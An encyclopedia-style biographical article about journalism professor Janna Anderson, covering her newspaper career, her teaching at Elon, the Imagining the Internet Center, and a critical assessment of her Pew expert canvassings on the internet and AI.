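# Janna Anderson: journalist, Elon University professor and founding director of the Imagining the Internet Center

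## From newspaper journalism to teaching at Elon University

Janna Quitney Anderson is a professor of journalism at Elon University in North Carolina and a former newspaper reporter and editor. She is best known for collecting predictions about digital life. Since the early 2000s, she and Lee Rainie, who led internet research at the Pew Research Center for many years, have asked engineers, scholars, technology journalists and other specialists what it will be like a decade or more ahead. They have published the answers in dozens of reports on subjects including cloud computing, online privacy and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Anderson was the founding director of Elon's Imagining the Internet Center and is now a senior researcher at its successor.

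Elon, called Elon College until 2001, is a private university in the town of Elon in central North Carolina. It is known largely for undergraduate teaching. The Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan organization in Washington, D.C., that studies public opinion and social trends and takes no positions on policy. It is best known for surveys of probability samples, groups drawn by chance from a known population, which let researchers extend the results to that population with a stated margin of error.

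Anderson's reports with Rainie instead use a canvassing, in which the researchers invite experts they have chosen to answer questions, mostly in writing. Those invited may ignore the request, so the percentages in the results describe only the people who replied. They have no margin of error and cannot be generalized to all experts or to the public.

### Twenty years in newspapers

Anderson studied at what is now Minnesota State University Moorhead. Her Elon University faculty page, *Janna Anderson*, lists one degree from there, a BA dated 1978. An older biography, Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Janna Quitney Anderson*, instead lists a BS from Moorhead State University, as the school was then called. Both are probably right, since *Code-Dependent*, an essay for Elon's annual President's Report, lists three degrees: a BA in mass communications, a BS in physical education and a BS in health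 education.

Anderson worked for newspapers for the next two decades, but the public record of that work is thin. Elon University's *Annual awards luncheon recognizes Elon faculty, staff for excellence* (2019) places those years in Minnesota and North Dakota, and Elon University (2008), announcing a teaching award, described her as a newspaper reporter and editor. Her faculty page calls the career "award-winning" but lists no employer, beat or prize from the period. Of these sources, only The Org's *Janna Quitney Anderson*, an entry in a commercial directory of organizations and their staff, names a newspaper, listing her as an editor and reporter at the Fargo Forum from 1978 to 1998.

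That is plausible, because Fargo, North Dakota, is across the Red River from Moorhead, and the dates run from her graduation to just before her move to Elon. But the entry is secondhand and has at least one error. It puts her at the Imagining the Digital Future Center from January 1999, 25 years before the center took that name. It is still unclear what she covered in Fargo, which pages she edited and what she won there.

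Her later journalism is much easier to trace, because she kept writing for news outlets after becoming an academic. In 2001 USA Today gave a full page to a package of articles about an Elon study of families' internet use, and dozens of other Gannett papers ran it too. In November 2007 the Raleigh News & Observer ran her article "Who Should Control the Internet?" on the front page of a section. Two years later she wrote four pieces for the technology site Ars Technica around that year's Internet Governance Forum in Egypt. The United Nations convenes the forum each year for governments, companies, engineers and civil society to discuss internet policy. One piece covered calls for the United States to give up control of the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, and another covered ways to speed up adoption of IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

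Anderson joined the Elon faculty in January 1999 and received an MA in journalism, with a concentration in emerging media, from the University of Memphis the same year. Elon's 2008 announcement gives 2000 as her first year at the university, but the earlier date is better supported because her faculty page lists her as advising the student newspaper and serving on a committee from 1999.

### Going online in 1994

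Anderson was still a newspaper journalist when she first used the internet, in 1994. More than twenty years later, in her President's Report essay, she wrote that "a new, wondrous, promising and scary future" had come into view. She linked this reaction to an earlier interest in innovation and in systems thinking, the study of how the parts of a whole affect one another. She saw the internet as such a system, one that would change everything else. By the time she reached Elon, she wrote, she had no doubt that she and her students should put their energy into it.

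In the essay, Anderson argues that people blindly rely on a worldwide mesh of software, hardware, databases, sensors and cameras that is glitchy and open to hackers. Changes in that mesh, she reasons, affect free expression, property, privacy, security, trust and relationships. If people identify the dangers and opportunities early, they can make informed choices about the future they want; otherwise, they may "fall victim to a tomorrow we never saw coming." Her least supported claim is that foresight leads to better decisions, because she gives no case in which a forecast changed what a government or a company did.

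A retrospective essay in a university's showcase of its own professors is not strong evidence of what Anderson thought in 1994, but her choices later in the decade support its account. She left newspapers, took a degree centered on emerging media, and made the newspaper's move to the web the subject of her first substantial research.

### The survey of online editors

Newspapers were moving online at the time. *Newspaper 2000 Abstracts*, which Kyshia posted in 2012 for the Association for Education in Journalism and Mass Communication (AEJMC), includes summaries of two studies of this change from the association's 2000 conference. Bruce Garrison of the University of Miami followed American dailies from 1994 to 1999 and found that online research in newsrooms had reached a critical mass. Anderson and M. David Arant, a journalism professor at Memphis, studied how newspapers published news on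 the web. In their study, 96 percent of the papers put news online at least daily, and nearly a third updated it more than once a day.

In October and November 1999, Anderson and Arant e-mailed a survey to more than 680 managers of online news operations, and 203 editors at daily newspapers responded, a little under 30 percent. The survey covered the editors' practices, problems and views on ethics. According to Elon University's press release on the results, *Online news managers say small staff sizes, demand for speed and scoops*, 47 percent of respondents said that the speed of the internet had eroded the practice of verifying facts before publishing them. Nearly one in three said that online outlets were less likely than print to follow the general ethical standards of journalism.

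The answers about working conditions help explain why. Sixty-seven percent of the managers published at least some breaking news online first, before it went through the editing that print stories received. Few of them had the staff to edit it separately. At 27 percent of the papers nobody worked exclusively on the online edition, and at another 19 percent one person did; the average was six full-time positions, counting sales and technical jobs. Forty-five percent had no ethics code or did not actively use the one they had.

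Almost all of the editors (97 percent) wanted journalism schools to require an ethics course that covered online work. Anderson and Arant saw that a required course would miss many of the people who ran news sites. The managers had spent an average of 17 years in the news business, but about half had not majored in journalism at any level. The researchers also wanted the industry to adopt written ethics protocols for online newsrooms, standard routines for fact-checking, and a uniform "Corrections & Clarifications" link, placed for instance at the top left of every news site's home page. They proposed labeling each correction in archived stories. At the time, readers had to hunt for corrections, and some sites ran none.

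These numbers reflect editors' opinions of their own trade, not counts of errors, and seven in ten of the people contacted did not reply. Editors who were already uneasy may have been more likely to reply. The press release also opens with a claim stronger than its figures support, that nearly half of the editors thought online papers were failing to uphold the ethical standards of print. The 47 percent figure came from a narrower question about verification, and the share for ethical standards in general was below a third.

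The academic version, Arant and Anderson's (2001) *Newspaper online editors support traditional standards*, had a different emphasis. It reported that online editors agreed that standards should be the same on the web as in print, and that many of them blamed the strain on speed and a shortage of staff. This is the more useful reading because money and procedures can help an editor who believes in checking facts but lacks the time, though not one who has stopped believing in it.

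Other groups of journalists also worried about verification. News executives in a later Pew Research Center survey were most troubled that the internet was making journalists laxer about accuracy and fact-checking, largely because the web rewards speed. Readers may have minded less. *Journalists Are Still Wary of Online News*, in American Journalism Review, describes a survey that the Online News Association commissioned of 1,397 journalists and 1,027 members of the online public. The journalists worried about the credibility of digital news, which the public considered a nonissue. The journalists may still have been right, since readers can seldom tell from a finished story whether anyone checked it.

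Anderson's other early research was on people who were slow to go online. She and a colleague, B. Lee, used Q methodology, in which participants rank a set of statements and researchers group people with similar rankings. The title of their 2000 working paper for Pew refers to why people don't embrace the internet and labels its subjects "assimilators, hoppers and sensors."

### In the classroom

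At Elon, Anderson taught reporting courses that included Media Writing and Reporting for the Public Good. She also taught The Future of the Internet, which Elon offered in both communications and its general curriculum, and a general-studies course named The Future, Now. Her other courses included Communications in a Global Age, for first-year students, and a graduate course on citizen and participatory news. By 2008, according to Elon University, she had taught nearly every journalism course at the school.

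From 1999 to 2005 she was faculty adviser to The Pendulum, Elon's student newspaper, and she revived the campus chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists. She and the dean of the School of Communications developed a new website for the school, which won first place in two national competitions in 2003, according to Elon University's *School of Communications announces faculty awards*. One person who later nominated her for a teaching award remembered her urging students to carry Flip cameras, which were small, simple video recorders, to gather sound and pictures for their written stories when professional newsrooms were only starting to do the same.

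Natalie Allison, who graduated in 2013 and went on to report for the Burlington Times-News, the Tennessean and Politico, gave the most specific account of what a student learned in Anderson's classes. In Elon University's *Natalie Allison ’13 joins The Washington Post White House reporting team*, she recalled Reporting for the Public Good as the class that taught her "how to be aggressive and persistent." Although Anderson was fascinated by the internet, she stressed shoe-leather reporting, which means knocking on doors instead of working by telephone or from a desk. Allison did this in her first newspaper job and again in Nashville. She said there were fewer physical doors to knock on in Washington, but the principle still applied. She also credited several other Elon professors, and a university's alumni news is unlikely to feature disappointed students.

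Anderson has received several honors for her teaching. The main one from outside Elon came in 2008, when the AEJMC's Newspaper Division named her its Outstanding Educator. Her faculty page lists the same award as National Journalism Teacher of the Year, from the News Division. The award is for preparing journalism students, advancing journalism education and promoting career development. Paul Parsons, then dean of Elon's School of Communications, wrote in support that "students choose to go into journalism because of her." In 2014, the year Elon made her a full professor, she was one of three finalists for the Scripps national journalism teacher of the year.

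Elon gave her its highest teaching honor, the Daniels-Danieley Award, in 2019. It goes to one full-time faculty member a year and recognizes sustained excellence, so candidates with seven or more years at the university usually get preference. According to Elon University's *Daniels-Danieley Award for Excellence in Teaching*, three senior professors, two past winners and a student from each of three honor societies choose the winner by secret ballot. They consider letters and other materials from nominators, which may or may not include student ratings or test results.

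In their letters, Anderson's nominators emphasized how hard she worked her students and how many hours she spent on their drafts. They praised her for going through assignments in detail, meeting students individually and keeping in touch with them long after they had left. One alumna, who had gone with her to Athens in 2006 to cover the first Internet Governance Forum, wrote that Anderson's high expectations had forced her to raise her own, and that she came home with the confidence to try for a career in documentary film.

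## Building the Imagining the Internet Center

Lee Rainie visited Elon in 2000, when Anderson had been there for less than two years. According to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, a timeline of the center's work, he suggested that she and another faculty member, Constance Ledoux Book, collect early predictions about the internet. His model was *Forecasting the Telephone*, a 1983 book by the communications scholar Ithiel de Sola Pool.

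Pool and his students wanted to know how well people had foreseen the telephone's effects on society. They read official documents, technical publications, speeches and marketing literature, and gathered 186 predictions spanning 65 years. Some people had expected the telephone to strengthen democracy, let workers move out of the cities and change how armies fought. Pool asked which forecasts had been good and why. According to Book and Frontani's *Forecasting the Internet* (2002), the best forecasts came from people who considered the technology and its market together.

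The date of Rainie's suggestion is uncertain. According to Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I*, published in January 2005, he brought the idea to Elon in mid-2001. Elon University's *A partnership in Internet research*, a web page from the same month, dates the start of the partnership to fall 2000, but the partners' first project had nothing to do with old predictions. Rainie may have proposed working together in 2000 and returned to Pool's book some months later.

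### One week in Ashley Woods

That first project was a study of how families used the internet. Elon sets January aside for short, experimental courses, and in January 2001 Anderson and 25 students used one to study 24 households in Ashley Woods, an upper-middle-class neighborhood near the university. Pew and Elon's provost paid for the work.

As Anderson explains in *One Neighborhood, One Week on the Internet*, the students interviewed the families at the beginning and end of the week. In between, the family members kept diaries of their time online, which the students collected every day. The students then wrote 50 feature stories about the families and about the internet's effects on their own relatives.

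Sixty-five people kept diaries for Anderson's study. They spent 23,856 minutes online, or 52 minutes per person per day, and more than a third of their sessions took place at work. Only three households had a high-speed connection. Fifty-two people used e-mail during the week, and 12 used instant messaging. The diary figures cover 25 families, one more than the count Anderson gives elsewhere, and she does not explain the difference.

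Most participants told the students that going online had transformed their lives in some way. Many believed they were in touch with distant friends and relatives more often because e-mail was quicker than letters. Others had researched a family member's cancer, planned trips or tracked down lost friends. The participants were well-off and had agreed to spend a week answering questions about the internet, and keeping a diary may have changed how much they used it. Anderson and Rainie told readers in their USA Today article, *24,000 minutes on the Internet*, that the findings were not statistically representative. The study works better as well-documented local journalism than as evidence about internet users in general.

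### Book's study of predictions

Book took up Pool's method first. Supported by a Pew grant, she worked with her colleague Michael Frontani and 12 students to look for predictions made between 1993, when the first easy-to-use web browser appeared, and 1995. They searched the news database Lexis-Nexis, concentrating on The New York Times and Wired, a magazine founded in 1993 to cover digital culture. They also used other newspapers and magazines, and *Being Digital*, a 1995 book by Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

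They found 244 predictions and sorted them with Pool's categories. Some predictions covered only how people would use the internet, some covered a use and the social change it would bring, and others covered the social effects of wide adoption. A last category held the rest. Book and Frontani tested whether different coders would sort the material the same way, and the coders agreed 89 to 100 percent of the time.

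Most of Pool's telephone predictions had an economic basis, while predictions about the internet more often concerned the exchange of ideas and information. This may reflect a real difference between the two technologies, but the choice of sources probably exaggerated it. Wired often had experts write about other experts and even about themselves, and many of them were enthusiastic about the free flow of information.

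Book and Frontani did not grade the predictions as right or wrong, because most were too vague to test. Most people wrote about what would happen "in the years ahead," but a few gave a number. Negroponte guessed that one billion people would be online by 2000. Vinton Cerf, an engineer who helped design the internet, came much closer with his prediction of 300 million by the end of the decade.

The study also cites an awkward finding from forecasting research: high school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate whether a technology would succeed. Book and Frontani answered that teenagers have no platform. Published predictions matter because inventors and companies read them and may try to make them come true. That is a good reason to study what prominent people expect, though it doesn't show that their predictions are right.

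### The Early 1990s Predictions Database

The book's results convinced the partners that a larger search was worthwhile, and in 2003 Pew gave Anderson more than $30,000 to run one. Harlan Makemson, who taught media history at Elon, assigned 65 students to spend several hours each finding and logging predictions. Anderson then spent six months checking and cleaning the data. Pew's 2005 report credits her with forming the class herself, but Elon's account is more detailed, and the university lists all 65 students by name.

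The researchers started over instead of adding to Book's 244 predictions, though they borrowed some of her categories. They spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s. For the next eight months they searched for those names in books, in newspaper and magazine databases, and through Google and two other search engines. They also included predictions they came across by people who were not on the list. They ended up with more than 4,200 statements by about 1,000 people, all from 1990 to 1995.

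Each entry gives the speaker, date, source and some context, and falls under one of eight topics, such as economic structures or controversial issues. According to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, the researchers also filed a paper copy of each original under a code made of the cataloger's initials and a number, such as JQA-0001 for Anderson's first. Keeping paper copies was sensible because many web pages from the 1990s have since disappeared.

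The collection is less reliable as a measure of opinion. The search began with 200 well-known names, which favors people who already had an audience. Elon University acknowledges that Negroponte and Bill Gates, who both wrote books of predictions, are slightly overrepresented, but it still considers the sample "representative," which is too generous. A count of optimists and pessimists in the database would be weak evidence of what most people, or even most engineers, expected at the time.

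Elon University's *The Top 25 Brief But Biting Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* includes the writer Steve Steinberg's 1994 prediction about video conferencing, "Distance will no longer be an excuse for not attending meetings," which has aged better than most in the collection. Elon's *The Top 20 Edgy/Incisive Internet Quotes of 1990-1995* includes Greg Blonder's 1995 forecast that by 2090 computers would be twice as smart as any human and would never lose at chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997.

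Also in 1995, Brian Carpenter complained that Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, "forgot to make an expiry date compulsory." He warned that information might stay online until it was five years out of date. New Statesman (2016) reprinted his remark and pointed to the promotional website for the 1998 film *You've Got Mail*, which was still online.

Anderson did not grade the predictions either because, according to Elon University, it was too soon to tell whether most of them were accurate. Paul Jones, writing on ibiblio, an online library in North Carolina, noted that Elon and Pew had begun their study earlier in the life of the technology than Pool had. The sources were therefore easier to find, and most of the people who had made the predictions were still alive. In 2004 Anderson and Rainie invited many of them to answer their first expert survey.

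### The 2005 book

Anderson also turned the collection into a book, *Imagining the Internet* (Anderson, 2005), with a foreword by Rainie. The book arranges the predictions by theme in 14 chapters. One chapter traces the phrase "information superhighway" from a government slogan to a cliché. Another collects forecasts of things the internet would end, including taxes, books, big cities and political parties.

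Her main historical argument is that the telegraph, radio, telephone, television and internet "followed identical plotlines." Inventors struggled to make each technology work and to find backers. Entrepreneurs then looked for ways to profit from it, and fights over patents, standards and monopolies eventually led them to accept some regulation. The pattern is useful, but "identical" is too strong. The US government paid for the internet's early networks and owned its main backbone until 1995, so the government was involved long before most of the entrepreneurs.

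The book contains more judgments about the predictions than the database does. Its last chapter covers predictions that had failed or looked unlikely, and draws on the work of Steven Schnaars, who had studied why technology forecasts go wrong. Schnaars argued that forecasters fall in love with a technology and ignore its market, lean toward optimism, and assume that people will have the same concerns in the future as they had in the past.

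Some of the predictions concerned intelligent machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robots to take over all work by 2040, and other thinkers imagined a networked "godmind" that would run the planet. Anderson suggested that such ideas might end up on "the discard pile of failed prophecies," but she did not rule them out. If the predictions were right, she thought, people needed to learn as soon as possible how networks work.

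In an excerpt that Pew published as *Why Predictions Matter* (2005), Anderson defends studying predictions with her usual argument that foresight leads to better choices. She is more cautious in the book itself, where she concedes that mistaken forecasts can get in the way of understanding a technology. Choice, a review magazine for academic libraries, named the book one of its top titles.

### When the center began

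Elon's pages give several founding dates for the Imagining the Internet Center because the work began years before the university set up a center to run it. The partnership with Pew and the planning for the neighborhood study date from 2000, which Imagining the Digital Future Center's *about elon university* gives as the founding year. Elon University's timeline puts the "formal start" in 2003, the year of the database grant. The university's page on Anderson also dates her directorship from 2003, as well as annual university funding of $7,500 to $12,000. But according to the timeline, the university did not formally establish a nonprofit center in the School of Communications and make her its director until 2007.

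The job titles Elon used at the time support the last of these dates. Elon University's *Anderson publishes new book on future of the Internet* described her as "director of Internet projects." In 2006, Elon University's *Future of Internet II news release* listed her as director of the Imagining the Internet "project." By August 2008, Elon was calling it the Imagining the Internet Center in its news. The research is most accurately dated to 2000 and the center to 2007.

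Anderson ran the center throughout, but others helped build it. Rainie supplied the idea and much of the early money. Book did the first study of predictions and later backed the center as an associate dean, associate provost and president of Elon. Elon University also credits Paul Parsons, the founding dean of the School of Communications, with supporting the center financially from 2001 to 2018.

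### The student reporting teams

In 2005 Elon began paying for small teams to attend technology conferences and interview participants on video. Anderson took one student, Scott Myrick, and a university staff member, Bryan Baker, on the first trip, to the Accelerating Change conference in California.

The next year she and Baker went to Athens for the first Internet Governance Forum with another student, Erin Barnett. They recorded interviews with participants, including Cerf. Back at Elon, Barnett edited the footage into a documentary, *Bridging the Digital Divide*, about the gap between people with and without internet access. It was selected for events during the following year's forum in Rio de Janeiro, and for conferences on broadcast education and undergraduate research. Anderson also went to Rio, with Book and a larger team of students and staff, and the two professors surveyed the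 delegates about internet policy.

The trips soon took two forms. At IGF-USA, the forum's American offshoot, which met each year in Washington, teams of about 20 covered the panels in articles and video, often on the same day. At the global forum, smaller teams asked participants the same few questions on camera. They posted each answer as a separate clip and grouped the clips by question.

In João Pessoa, Brazil, in 2015, for example, six students and two or three faculty and staff members interviewed nearly 100 of the forum's 1,200 participants. They asked five questions about the future of the internet and collected almost 500 clips. In Paris in 2018, the team asked which new tools looked most promising, how to encourage global cooperation and how to deal with the hardest problems in communications. It interviewed more than 150 people from 55 countries, according to Elon University's timeline.

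The Imagining the Digital Future Center credits Anderson with leading student teams that recorded more than 6,000 interviews with thousands of people at 29 events between 2005 and 2018. That total, which averages over 200 interviews per event, probably counts clips instead. According to Elon University, the team that went to Geneva in 2017 interviewed only 180 people, whose answers filled nearly 900 clips, or about five each. If that ratio held at the other events, the teams interviewed some 1,200 people, which is still a large number for undergraduates.

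Elon paid for much of the event coverage, and some of the rest of the money came from the groups that the students were covering. Pew did not fund it. The Internet Society, a nonprofit that works on internet standards and policy, paid for travel to its anniversary conferences in 2012 and 2017. The Elon team members were the only journalists invited to the Internet Hall of Fame ceremonies held alongside those conferences. Elon University reported that the society also gave the center $28,000. Anderson sat on the IGF-USA steering committee from 2009 to 2017, while her students reported on IGF-USA meetings. Most newspapers would avoid such arrangements. The arrangements probably did little harm to interviews that simply recorded people's hopes and fears, but they make the coverage a poor source of criticism of the organizers.

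### The end of the trips

The trips ended after Rochelle Ford succeeded Parsons as dean. According to Elon University's timeline, Ford "completely cut all funding and university support" for the traveling teams in 2018–2019. Anderson edits the site that carries the timeline, so the account comes from someone whose program lost funding. The timeline doesn't give the amount or a reason, and it stresses that the decision came long before the Covid-19 pandemic.

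Ford's reasons are still unclear. Elon University's *ElonComm Annual Report 2019* (2019), her school's first under her deanship, still gave Imagining the Internet its own section. The travel did not stop at once either. In July 2019 a team of 20 students covered IGF-USA in Washington, and in September five people went to Costa Rica for that year's Hall of Fame ceremony. In late November a team of ten interviewed more than 100 participants at the global forum in Berlin. The cut may have applied only to later trips, or outside money may have paid for the 2019 ones.

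Berlin is the last trip on the timeline. From then on, Anderson's expert surveys with Rainie were the center's main work.

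## The expert canvassings with Lee Rainie of Pew

Like Anderson, Lee Rainie came to internet research from journalism. He covered American politics for the New York Daily News and other publications, and was managing editor of U.S. News & World Report from 1987 to 1999. He then directed the Pew Internet Project for 24 years. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center, he and his team produced more than 850 reports there.

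Rainie's series with Anderson began in 2004, when a suggestion from the futurist Bruce Sterling inspired him to fund the first web survey of experts. By the summer of 2022 they were on their 15th round. Cambria Press published book-length versions of the first five, from *Up for Grabs* to *Battle for Control*, with Anderson as lead author.

### Who did the work

Pew paid for much of the research and published the reports. Anderson worked for Pew as a senior contract researcher for nearly 20 years while teaching at Elon. Her center helped design the studies and collect and analyze the answers, and Pew's staff handled copyediting, graphics and publicity. Rainie, whose project at Pew helped pay for the school's research, also sat on the national advisory board of Elon's School of Communications, as Elon noted in *National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine features Imagining the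 Internet research*.

According to Elon University, Anderson was the lead writer of all the Elon-Pew reports on the center's website. The bylines suggest that "most" would be safer than "all", although the order of names doesn't prove who led the writing. Her name comes first on many, including Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (2018) and Anderson, Rainie and Vogels's *Experts Say the 'New Normal' in 2025 Will Be Far More Tech-Driven* (2021). But Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) lists Aaron Smith, a senior researcher at Pew, ahead of her. Kathleen Stansberry of Elon comes first on a 2019 report about the next 50 years of digital life, and Anderson is third on Vogels, Rainie and Anderson's *Predicting the Internet* (2020).

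### From invitation to report

The tenth canvassing, in the summer of 2018, shows how the process worked. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), the researchers started with a list of people from earlier rounds and the 1990s database. They added AI researchers, executives, officials, academics and activists with an interest in the topic. They invited more than 10,000 "experts and members of the interested public." Invitees could share the link, and a few did.

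The online form was open from July 4 to August 6. For the AI question, respondents first read that some people expected growing dependence on AI to bring mostly positive results and others expected widespread difficulties. They then chose the more likely of two outcomes for 2030. In one, AI would enhance human capacities, and most people would be better off most of the time than they were in 2018. In the other, it would "lessen human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off.

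Next, respondents explained their choice in writing. The researchers asked them to describe how people and machines would work together in 2030 and to give an example from a setting such as a workplace, a family or a clinic. They also asked about respondents' hopes and fears, and what actions might lead to the best future.

These written answers fill most of the 122-page report. Anderson and her colleagues grouped them into five concerns: loss of control over one's life, abuse of data, loss of jobs, dependence that erodes people's skills, and "mayhem," which covers autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda. They also drew three remedies from the answers: cooperation across borders, policies that direct AI toward the common good, and economic and political changes that put people first.

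The table of themes uses words such as "many" and "some" instead of counts. Pew describes the invitations and the wording in detail but doesn't explain how the researchers sorted the answers. Without a check on the coding like Book and Frontani's, the themes are a good guide to what respondents worried about but not to how common each worry was.

About half of the respondents stayed anonymous. The others appear with their names and job titles, though they spoke for themselves and not for their employers. Anonymous respondents could describe their background, and one quotation in 2014 came from "the CEO of a professional not-for-profit society." Elon posted the complete sets of signed and anonymous answers to the 2014 and 2023 reports on its website, so readers can check what the researchers left out.

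One round usually produced several reports, so the dozens of reports came from far fewer groups of respondents. The round that began in late 2013 had eight questions and led to eight reports, one of which the partners did not make public, according to Elon University. The 2018 form also included questions about the 50th anniversary of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Stansberry, Anderson and Rainie used those answers for their 2019 report.

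### What the 63 percent means

In the best-known result from 2018, 63 percent of respondents expected most people to be better off in 2030 and 37 percent did not. More than 10,000 people were invited, and fewer than one in ten replied. Of the 979 people who answered the AI question, 25 picked neither outcome. Since the two percentages add up to 100, they must describe the other 954, or roughly 600 optimists and 350 pessimists.

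Anderson and Rainie did not choose those 954 people at random, so the usual formula for a margin of error does not apply. That formula measures how much a result would vary by luck if researchers drew many random samples from the same population. If the sample had been random, the margin of error would have been 1.96 × √(0.63 × 0.37 / 954), or about three percentage points.

The result also cannot be extended to everyone on the invitation list. Suppose the list had exactly 10,000 names and included everyone who replied. The share of optimists on it could then range from about 6 percent, if everyone who did not reply was a pessimist, to about 96 percent, if they were all optimists. Neither extreme is likely, but the data do not show where in that range the true figure lies.

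The word "experts" can also mislead. Of the 519 respondents who answered questions about themselves, 33 percent were professors or teachers, 17 percent were research scientists and 13 percent were futurists or consultants. Only 8 percent were technology developers or administrators. About 70 percent lived in North America. VentureBeat (2018) nevertheless called the respondents "technologists" in a headline about the pessimistic 37 percent. Fortune (2018) wrote that Pew had "surveyed" them, a word many readers would associate with a poll.

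### The turn to AI

By 2014, AI had its own report. In a canvassing from November 2013 to January 2014, the researchers asked whether AI and robots would "have displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025." They invited more than 12,000 people, including subscribers to academic and Pew mailing lists. Of the 1,896 who answered, 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no.

The optimists argued that technology had always created jobs, that some work would always need people, or that little would change in ten years. The pessimists said that automation was now reaching white-collar work and moving too fast for people to retrain. Both groups thought that schools were preparing students badly.

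Pew's summary described the 48 percent as expecting machines to displace "significant numbers" of workers, but the question was about the balance between jobs lost and jobs created. Many people in the 52 percent also expected machines to take over many jobs. Although 2025 has passed, the question is still hard to settle because it did not specify a country or a way to decide which jobs AI had created or destroyed.

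Some of the written answers are easier to judge. Vinton Cerf, by then a vice president at Google, predicted that "Google search is likely to become a dialog," and it has. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst, expected that teenagers hoping for tips would no longer deliver pizzas, but they still do.

The 2018 canvassing widened the subject from jobs to human welfare. In June 2021 Anderson, Rainie and Emily Vogels of Pew published a report on whether AI design would focus more on the common good by 2030. Most respondents doubted it would. According to Elon University, their main worry was that AI development was dominated by companies competing for profit and governments seeking to watch and control people. They disagreed about whether quantum computing would help make AI more ethical.

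Pew Research Center's February 2023 report, *The Future of Human Agency*, is about people's ability to make and control the decisions that shape their lives. The canvassing took place between June 29 and August 8, 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers asked whether, by 2035, AI systems would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions relevant to their lives. Of 540 respondents, 56 percent said no and 44 percent said yes. Only 342 explained their answer in writing.

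This question was about design, and a respondent who answered "no" might have expected people to lose control altogether, to keep it with some difficulty, or to keep it over a large minority of decisions. Elon's timeline reports that the majority expected people to go on losing agency to technology, but the question's wording doesn't fully support that.

Sixty-three percent of the experts gave the hopeful answer in 2018 and 44 percent did in 2022, but this does not show that experts grew gloomier, because different people were answering different questions about different years. The number of people who answered at least one question also fell, from 2,551 in the 2013–14 round to 985 in 2018 and 540 in 2022, though the researchers invited at least 10,000 each time. The people who still reply may be unusually committed to the exercise.

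### Objections and the case for the written answers

Anderson and Rainie acknowledge that their participants are self-selected, and they warn in their reports that the results are "not projectable" to any other population. They have said less about repeat participants. According to Elon University, many of the most knowledgeable contributors have spent an hour or more a year on the surveys over two decades. Cerf, the researcher danah boyd and the programmer Seth Finkelstein took part in the rounds behind the 2014, 2018 and 2023 reports. In 2014 the researchers also sought out people who had made "insightful predictions" in earlier rounds. This probably improved the quotations, but it also meant that the researchers' judgment of past answers influenced the next set of percentages.

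Many of the questions combine several claims. In 2018, neither option fit a respondent who believed that AI would weaken human autonomy but still leave most people better off, for example through better medicine. Oscar Gandy, a communication scholar, objected to the premise that people and machines would "collaborate." Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist then at MIT, thought the right question was "What will we choose to do?" rather than what would happen. The reports also sometimes mix hope with expectation. The 2018 question asked which outcome was more likely, but Anderson and her colleagues described the 63 percent as "hopeful." In 2023, the 44 percent were people who "hope or expect" that humans will have easy control.

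Another weakness is that the canvassings don't ask for probabilities, so someone who is 51 percent sure of an outcome counts the same as someone who is 99 percent sure. Forecasting tournaments ask for probabilities and grade them, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. If the event happens, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10 percent scores 0.81. Over many questions, the scores show who forecasts well. The canvassings cannot identify good forecasters this way, and most of their questions are too loosely worded to grade anyway.

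Detailed criticism from outside seems to be rare. One example is Doug Hill's blog post *A critical review of Pew's survey on automation and jobs* (2014), written after he read the whole report. Hill doubted that all of the respondents had real expertise and thought some of their answers made little sense. He noted, for instance, that respondents who expected automation to create jobs often meant jobs for programmers and engineers, who would be automating other people's work. He also complained that the word "climate" appeared nowhere in the report.

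Hill's favorite comment came from John Markoff of the New York Times, who told the researchers that they had not allowed the answer he thought was correct, "too hard to predict." This is a fair objection to the forced choice, and a "don't know" option would have been an easy remedy. The complaint about climate is weaker, because the researchers had asked about jobs. Hill also wrote as someone who believes technology develops largely on its own, and he was impatient with respondents who thought society could direct it.

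Anderson values the canvassings more for what people write than for the percentages. In a talk at the National Academies, she described the thousands of opinions she and Rainie had collected as "a revealing sampling of people's greatest hopes and fears for the future." Elon also values the answers for identifying issues that need attention now. The better answers support these modest claims, and Judith Donath's from 2018 is far more valuable than her multiple-choice response. Donath, who studies online social life, predicted that by 2030 programs would "compose many of our messages" and that people would turn to bots for advice on what to wear and whom to marry. She warned that such companions would appear to want friendship but would serve the companies and politicians behind them.

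### Looking back from 2020

In December 2020 Vogels, Rainie and Anderson reviewed some of the predictions that experts had made for that year. They compared each prediction with later research and events and judged it in prose, without scores. The online version, Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020), also has new interviews with nine of the original respondents.

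| Scenario for 2020 | Canvassing | Majority view | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet use makes people more intelligent | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Evidence on both sides |
| The internet makes people more tolerant | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | Growing worries about polarization |
| Western technology firms face penalties for helping repressive governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Neither this nor the alternative came true |
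| English displaces some other languages | 2005–06 | 57% disagreed | Skeptics "somewhat accurate," but English still leads online |
| Virtual reality makes people more productive and addicts many | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Not yet |
| Most well-equipped users spend time in augmented or virtual worlds | 2007–08 | 55% agreed | Not yet |
| Work and personal time merge, to people's benefit | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | "Indisputably true" |
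| Anyone anywhere has very cheap mobile access | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Wide coverage, but uneven prices and use |
| Online cooperation makes institutions much more responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |

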